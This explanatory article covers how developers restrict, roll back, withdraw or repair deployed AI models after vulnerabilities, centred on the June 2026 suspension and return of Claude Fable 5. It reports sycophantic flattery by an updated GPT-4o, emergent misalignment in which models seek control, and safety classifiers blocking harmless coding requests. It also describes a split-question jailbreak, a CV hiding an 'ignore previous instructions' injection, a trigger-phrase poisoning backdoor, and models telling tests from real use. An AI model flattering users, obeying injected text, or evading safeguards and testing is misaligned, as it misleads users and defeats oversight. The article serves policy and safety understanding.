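# Withdrawing or Updating a Deployed AI Model After a Vulnerability Is Found

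## What is being decided when a deployed model turns out to be vulnerable

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many purposes, often in products built by companies other than its developer. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on foundation models. If a developer learns after release that its model can be made to behave dangerously, it can withdraw the model, keep it running with some uses cut off, or repair it and show that the repair is safe. Each option can hurt someone. An attacker may exploit the flaw while it stays open, a sudden withdrawal stops the work of people who did nothing wrong, and a hurried repair can break things that worked before.

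A vulnerability here means a reproducible way to make a deployed model, or the system around it, behave harmfully in ways the developer did not intend. This excludes a strange answer that nobody can reproduce. It also excludes a harmful feature that the developer built deliberately, which is more a matter for regulators and courts than for a repair team.

### The layers of a deployed model

The core of a model is its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training sets these numbers. Engineers feed the model enormous numbers of examples rather than writing instructions for each task, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters whenever the model makes a mistake. This first stage takes weeks or months. In a second stage, fine-tuning, the developer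 trains the model further on selected examples or rewards it for answers that people rate highly.

The public uses a larger system built around the parameters. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Most such systems have a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. They often have safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email. Access controls determine who may use the model, for what, and how often. A safeguard is any mechanism, inside the model or around it, that prevents or limits harmful use.

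Two products can share a model and still carry quite different risks, because risk also depends a good deal on the layers around it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 was released with fewer safeguards to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

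It also means that a developer can often repair a flaw somewhere other than where it arose. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The likely cause was a change in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI first changed the system prompt on a Sunday night, which left the model's parameters unchanged. On Monday it began a rollback, replacing the current version with an earlier one, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier notice about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and additional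 guardrails.

Some flaws lie wholly outside the model. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one in ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program that displayed the model's output as web content. The program had switched off sanitisation, which strips out anything a browser might run as code, so an attacker could use the model's output to carry a malicious script into someone's browser. Retraining the model would be an indirect fix, since the fault is in the code that displays the text.

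### Four kinds of finding

The best-known kind of vulnerability is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a model may refuse to tell a car thief how to hot-wire a car, but answer if he asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an old car and in another how its wiring works, because each question looks innocent. Most jailbreaks unlock something narrow, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour and is much more serious. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully immune, and Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers keep updating models against newly found attacks while attackers look for the next one. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore weak grounds for withdrawing a model, and what the jailbreak gives access to matters more.

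In a second kind of finding, the attacker never interacts with the model directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may do so. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works because a language model processes its whole input as one stretch of text to continue, with no firm boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's data.

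Database software once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by making the database treat instructions and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix. The advice is to limit the damage through the other layers. For example, a system should not have access to powerful tools while it is reading email from strangers.

Training can also introduce harmful behaviour, either deliberately or by accident. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) fine-tuned models on a poisoned data set in which a trigger phrase accompanied some of the harmful questions, aiming to make the models comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared but stay safe otherwise. Someone who tests such a model without knowing the trigger may find nothing wrong. OpenAI did not intend its GPT-4o update to be sycophantic, and testing largely missed that problem too. The automated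 evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

The last kind is a dangerous ability that nobody noticed before release. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe an invented company that raises its hourly limit on user prompts. The old limit had been stalling programs that let the model work through long tasks on its own. The higher limit makes these programs practical, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The model's parameters have not changed, and no one has broken through a safeguard. Testing before release may miss such abilities, and it has become less dependable because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as Bengio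 and colleagues report. Blocking one particular prompt does little good here, because the dangerous ability is available through ordinary use.

These kinds of vulnerability overlap. People may first discover a dangerous ability through a jailbreak, and an injected instruction may trigger a planted behaviour. It still helps to know which kind a model has, because a new classifier might adequately block a narrow jailbreak but leave a planted behaviour in the model's parameters.

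### From restriction to withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment corrections" for the actions a developer can take on a model already in service. The mildest are restrictions, which keep the model running while cutting off some users, features or kinds of request. A developer can ban particular accounts or admit only approved customers. It can also cap the number of prompts per hour, filter answers, reduce the amount of text the model handles at once, stop customers from fine-tuning the model, disable web browsing, or prohibit use in high-stakes settings. A rollback goes further in one sense, since it replaces the whole current version with an earlier one. Users still have a model to work with, but the rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the flaw.

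Withdrawal, also called de-provisioning, is among the most drastic responses. The developer ends access for all users, temporarily or permanently. O'Brien and colleagues' list goes further: cutting power to the machines, destroying the model and its data, and a moratorium on any return until independent reviewers approve. The idea of stopping has some support in the industry. Nine of the twelve developers' safety policies published by December 2025 set conditions for halting deployment plans, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

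Companies have pulled models before. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. But when a model has run inside other firms' products for a year, the developer has to think about the fallback, which is the model, system or manual procedure that takes over when the main model is blocked or unavailable. The fallback matters most in an availability-critical use, where losing the model can itself cause serious harm. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about the raised prompt limit, the company restores the limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers such as emergency services.

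Repairs range from quick patches to certified safe updates. A quick patch might be a new sentence in the system prompt, released the same night after a few tests. A certified safe update is a change to a model or its safeguards that the developer releases with evidence, checked against a stated requirement, that it is safe. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) give a strict mathematical version in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They choose a measurable property, such as accuracy on an earlier task, and set a limit on how bad it may get. They then compute a region of parameter values within which the property provably stays inside the limit, and confine every update to that region. Under their definition, an update that changes nothing counts as safe if the model already met the requirement. A certificate of this sort guards against new damage, but showing that the update fixes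 the vulnerability takes a separate requirement and separate evidence.

A developer can both withdraw a model and update it. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company whose filters are failing removes all access to its model, strengthens its defences, tests that the problem is gone, perhaps has outsiders certify the result, and then restores service. Fable 5 followed roughly this course. It went out of service on June 12, 2026 over a reported bypass and came back on July 1 with a new classifier that government researchers had tested. A developer therefore decides how much of the model to keep available during the repair and, separately, how much evidence to require that the repair works before restoring full service.

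### Why the software recipe fits badly

When ordinary software has a flaw, engineers find the faulty lines, correct them, run tests and send out a patch. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that this routine can carry over to language models. Their patch is a short string of learned numbers that the customer places in front of every input, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. On Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, it cut the share of test prompts that drew toxic text from 92.5% to 18.3%, while the score on a broad knowledge exam barely changed (45.7% before, 45.1% after). Such a patch is easy to distribute and, since it sits outside the model, presumably easy to remove.

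In a separate experiment on the same model, Arif and colleagues found that further patching could weaken an earlier fix. They trained a patch against toxic text, which brought the toxic share down to 43%, then trained it further against gender bias and harmful requests. The later rounds did well on their own targets, but the toxic share rose back to 85%. This is called a regression, meaning that an update breaks something that worked or makes something unsafe that was safe before. Averaging three separately trained patches into one worked even less well. The toxic share was 99%, and the model refused fewer harmful requests than it did with no patch.

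Such results arise partly because the behaviour is learned. No line of code contains the rule "do not explain how to make a weapon", so the developer cannot simply correct a line. The developer has to push the model's behaviour in a general direction, which may also change related behaviour. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how much related behaviour changes. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given harmful help. Using subsets of these cases from four of the models, they tested four repair methods that shift a model's internal signals while it runs. For each case they wrote variants of the harmful prompt, which the repaired model ought to refuse, and ten harmless prompts with similar wording or structure, which it ought to answer.

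One repair method, tested on Llama-3.1-8B, raised the refusal rate for the harmful prompts from 31.2% to 81.5%, but it also lowered the answer rate for similar harmless prompts from 97.1% to 70.8%. The repair therefore produced many false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. The general exam score fell by 0.07 of a percentage point, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen almost no side effect. The main tests used small models and one family of repair methods, so the exact figures should not be applied to a large commercial system with a separate classifier. The same kind of side effect does occur in such systems, though. Anthropic acknowledges that its new classifier for Fable 5 flags harmless coding requests more often.

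Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also produce misbehaviour far outside the subject of the training data, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, for example, tend to seek control and violate privacy. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still unsettled why narrow training has such wide effects. This makes it harder for anyone planning a repair by fine-tuning to know in advance which behaviours to check afterwards.

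Patches to ordinary software can also do damage. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* reports that when AI coding agents tried to repair flaws in programs built around language models, between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failed attempts failed only because they broke normal functions. But those programs came with tests of what they were supposed to do, and the tests exposed the damage. A foundation model has no complete specification, because nobody can list everything people use it for or define the right answer to every possible request. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that repeating all the original checks after each change is often impractical too, because it takes too much computing power or time, or because the training data is inaccessible.

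### Served models and open-weight models

Almost everything so far assumes that the developer still controls the model. This is true when users access it through a website or API and the parameters stay on machines run by the developer or its partners. The developer can then change any layer for all users, within hours if necessary. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to such models and say that most of its restrictions can't be enforced on open models.

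An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a repaired version and ask people to switch, but cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy also chooses its system prompt, its tools and whether it has a classifier, so the developer does not control these outer layers either. Safeguards trained into the parameters come with each copy, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses that a user can remove them by fine-tuning with very little computing power. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to build in stronger protection before release, such as encryption that lets only authorised users modify the parameters, but acknowledges that such methods are at an early stage.

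## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for all users on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing it. It could cut off everyone at the same time because Fable 5 is a served model. The US government had demanded an end to access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

### Three days in service

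Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Because the two share a model, Fable 5 relied heavily on its safeguards to prevent misuse of those skills. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also set the safety classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. The margin is meant to ensure that someone who gets slightly past a classifier will usually get only help that does little damage. As a result, ordinary users have some harmless requests refused. An Anthropic executive acknowledged this to Fortune (2026) at launch, though in the company's early data at least 95% of sessions ran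 on Fable 5 alone, without falling back to an older Opus model.

The government had examined the model before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department's own tests raised no significant concern either, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Anthropic maintains that the government explicitly approved the release, but it is hard to know what that approval amounted to. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called only for a voluntary scheme in which, according to Thomas, Freifeld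 and Seetharaman, developers could offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release.

Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that the new models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

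At 1:15 p.m. on Friday, June 12, administration officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to pull its most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic asked what the concern was. In calls with senior officials, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow, and Bessent replied that Amodei was making a bad decision. An export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

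Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive required a licence to distribute either model abroad or share it with any foreign national, including green-card holders in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties. American citizens could in principle have kept their access, but the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. Nolan notes that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that export-control experts doubted that the law applied to a model that people use remotely.

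### How much the bypass gave away

Anthropic's defence rested mainly on a comparison with other models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If that is right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers, because they could get the same help from other models, including a Chinese one that a US order could not suspend.

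Some people with less at stake agreed. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has served on US government advisory bodies, read the research after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had merely got the model to do defenders' everyday work of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. In her view, removing this behaviour would inevitably make the model worse at defence.

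FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a different account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Nobody has published evidence for this stronger claim.

However, the comparison Anthropic published on June 30 covers only the flaws in the Amazon report, which were already public or had been planted by the researchers. A weak model may well find an easy flaw that a strong model also finds, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same technique would have helped someone find a hard one. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment that would. Someone would use the reported technique with Fable 5 to attack real, unpatched code in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5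 could not, then compare the result with attempts using those two models. Still, all the published evidence suggests that the bypass is minor.

### Why officials acted

Lutnick's stated reason in the directive was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. This explains why the order was based on nationality. It explains the timing less well, because foreigners had been able to use Fable 5 since Tuesday with no objection from the government.

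Officials speaking to reporters focused more on Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had been reckless and had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources added that the government had told Anthropic its release would be the first test case for the new executive order. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials then acted reluctantly. Axios also reported that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

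People close to Anthropic dispute most of this. They say that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that the first call contained a demand to take the model down but no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. They also say that Anthropic revoked access for the foreign entity, a global telecom company, without needing a threat. The two accounts of June 12 may be closer than they sound. Amodei apparently declined to take the model down voluntarily, arguing that the bypass was narrow, and an official who thought the danger urgent could easily have heard this as a refusal to deal with it.

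In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. He would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said the law did not require one for this type of letter. The department has not released any technical assessment of the bypass that it made before 5:21 p.m.

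Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers. The argument is strong because every current safeguard has narrow jailbreaks, but it leaves open what finding would be serious enough to justify a recall. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process based on technical facts.

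### The return and its terms

Senior Anthropic staff travelled to Washington that weekend and talked with officials for about two weeks. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of June 26 in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list held more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls on Fable 5 remained. This order makes sense if the government cared mostly about who used the models, because it could vet Mythos 5's customers one by one, while Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account and had to rely on its safeguards.

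On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The next day, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own products, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

For the repair, Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new safety classifier that blocks the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the same flaws, and that a filter tuned to one known technique does not stop techniques that nobody has found yet.

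The new classifier produced extra false positives in routine coding and debugging, as one would expect from Moussouris's argument. Anthropic did not say how many, but it promised to refine the classifier. In August it refined a separate filter for biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this change cut fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests.

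According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about the repaired model, but it makes the June 12 order harder to understand. If the safeguards were that strong before the repair, the new classifier can't be the whole reason the government treated the model as a danger on June 12 but not on June 30. The government also lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, which the classifier was not built for. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

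Anthropic's promises probably counted for a good deal. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three that Lutnick recorded in the letter lifting the controls: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. As Thomas and colleagues reported, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic's public version has four parts:

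- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, chosen government partners get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand while they test.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks, notify the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them independently.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and give the government computing power for testing.
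- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. It opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit new jailbreaks of Fable 5.

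### Reactions

The order drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulating AI. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) quotes the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky, who complained that any startup building frontier models was now "at the mercy of the government". Senator Mark Warner wants Congress to legislate for the testing and approval of such models and thinks export restrictions may sometimes be justified. But he told CyberScoop, in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, that these decisions need a transparent process with consistent standards, and he questioned whether objective security concerns had driven this one. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. This seems a serious drawback,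 since officials depend heavily on developers to tell them what new models can do.

Security professionals objected to the order in a letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, writing that it had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, while Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported more than 100.

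Some observers also blamed Anthropic, which they thought had brought the trouble on itself by warning for years about the dangers of advanced AI. A technology policy expert in Washington told FOX Business that a company that leads the conversation on AI safety should expect a tough response if it then seems reluctant to address a safety concern.

People abroad focused less on the bypass than on how easily the US government could cut off their access. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch", and the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, as infrastructure that whoever controls it can unplug. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was suspended.

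### A quarrel with one company, or a policy for all

Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months before the Amazon report. After the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The day after the suspension, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right. Sacks and a White House official denied that the suspension was connected to the earlier dispute. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which is responsible for government cybersecurity, had no part in the June 12 decision. In an interview with Sy and Hudgins, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said many people were asking whether the fight was about Anthropic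 or about every frontier model in the United States.

The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is the best evidence on this. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said it did so because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need government approval for each customer or to be limited to around 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

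OpenAI complied with the request and began the limited preview on June 26. It wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. After CAISI ran further tests, the company announced a public launch for July 9. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official objected to press reports of a "green light" and insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". But in July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the department had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

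The government seems to have had a general worry about models of this strength, so it probably did not act purely out of a grudge against Anthropic. Its relationship with the company may still have affected how it acted. OpenAI had been showing officials its model since before the Fable 5 suspension, and received a request rather than an order with penalties. Politics aside, OpenAI's case was also easier because the public did not have GPT-5.6 yet, so limiting its release interrupted nobody's work.

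The nationality problem is probably the most useful part of the case for other withdrawals. Anthropic could shut down a model within hours, but it could not block users by nationality because it had never needed to check it. A partial restriction therefore became a complete withdrawal. Two weeks later, Anthropic had a list of approved organisations and could restore Mythos 5 to those organisations. A developer that already knows who its critical customers are could restrict access selectively on the first day.

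As thezvi noted, cutting off all foreigners also had the side effect of shutting out the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps test Anthropic's safeguards, while Anthropic was repairing them. The institute later missed the next model's pre-release testing too, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In September, only selected US organisations could use that model's less restricted version, Mythos 5.1.

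## Confirming a vulnerability and grading its severity

Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was, and they had no agreed method for settling the question. A developer that receives a report of a vulnerability has to reproduce the finding, compare it with what people can already get from other models and tools, estimate how broadly the technique works, and grade the severity. The grade helps the developer decide whether to withdraw the model or keep it running.

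### Getting the report to the developer

Outside researchers who find a jailbreak often have trouble reporting it to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for doing so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products. A user can mark an answer as unsafe, but cannot describe the method that produced it and gets no acknowledgement.

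SpaceXAI asks people to email such reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of the model giving step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The team may just be overworked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, because recording a risk creates evidence that someone could later use against the company.

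Even where researchers have a way to report a vulnerability, they may have to accept strict secrecy terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay researchers for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may therefore not be free to warn others whose models are also vulnerable to it.

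Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that researchers outside these programmes have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak to a developer. This goes slightly too far, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has an open form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats.

The HackerOne channel that Anthropic opened for Fable 5 after the suspension has much better terms, though it pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, since the risks from weapons-related jailbreaks are hardly smaller than those from cybersecurity jailbreaks.

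### Reproducing the finding

The developer next has to get the same behaviour out of the model itself. For this it needs the exact prompts, the model version and the full answers. It should also try variations on the prompts, as CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends, because a test of the original wording alone may make the flaw look smaller than it is. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a think tank in Washington.)

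A developer cannot do any of this if it has only heard the finding described. In June, Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of the bypass, while the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". A credible source is a good reason to investigate quickly, but Anthropic still needed the prompts and answers to check what the model had done. Moussouris, who appraised the written report, said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to Willison (2026). Her appraisal was a useful outside check, although Anthropic had picked her.

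Some reported jailbreaks are disputed. SecurityWeek covered an AI hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, which Anthropic denied. Such claims are hard to judge partly because a safeguard can fail without releasing anything dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and harmless work such as debugging. Someone who gets a low-risk request through Fable 5's safety margin has bypassed the classifier but gained very little.

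The developer also has to check that the answer is as harmful as it looks. A model may seem to comply while giving advice that is vague or wrong. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to jailbreak Anthropic's models. Five other models judged every apparent success again, and it counted only if at least four agreed. This filters out many one-off misjudgements. But all five models may make the same mistake, so a human expert should also read the answers before the developer withdraws a model because of them.

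### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

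| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
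| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, and ease of weaponisation measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that helps even expert hackers but takes a very skilled prompter to reproduce would score high on the first and low on the second. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the model's answers. If the model produces twenty supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which two are real, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still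 has to supply the expertise.

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off the model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces an SQL injection example found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

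If the capability gain is zero, the grader assigns CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This makes the comparison with other tools the most important part of the grading. That comparison was also the main point in dispute over Fable 5, where Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report.

The grader may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

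- The model has produced something serious enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes considerably more dangerous in combination with other unfixed findings.

This rule stops a developer from working out a high grade and then persuading itself to lower it. It offers less protection earlier, when someone has to score the capability gain as, for example, a zero or a one. A developer that wanted a low grade would argue for a lower score at that point, because a zero would end the grading.

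Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, to show that a jailbreak's severity grade depends on when the grader assigns it. In two versions of the example, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find the flaw before any other tool can. The capability gain is large, so the jailbreak is serious. In the third version, someone gets a present-day model to do the same thing, but the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the grade falls to CJS-0.

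The same is likely to happen to many current findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A developer should therefore date its grades and repeat the comparison periodically, particularly if an old grade is its reason for keeping a restriction. The ban on lowering a grade presumably applies only within one assessment, since the Log4Shell example would otherwise make no sense.

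### What the scale leaves out

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, so a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon must be graded another way. CNAS proposes four axes that could apply to any subject: how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, how many people can obtain it, and its "depth". Depth measures whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. The CJS scale has no axis for depth, though a jailbreak that lasts through a long task would probably score higher on some of its axes.

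Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also points out that none of the CJS axes measures what the model has access to, even though the same jailbreak is a minor problem in a customer-service chatbot and a serious one in a model that can operate a company's live systems.

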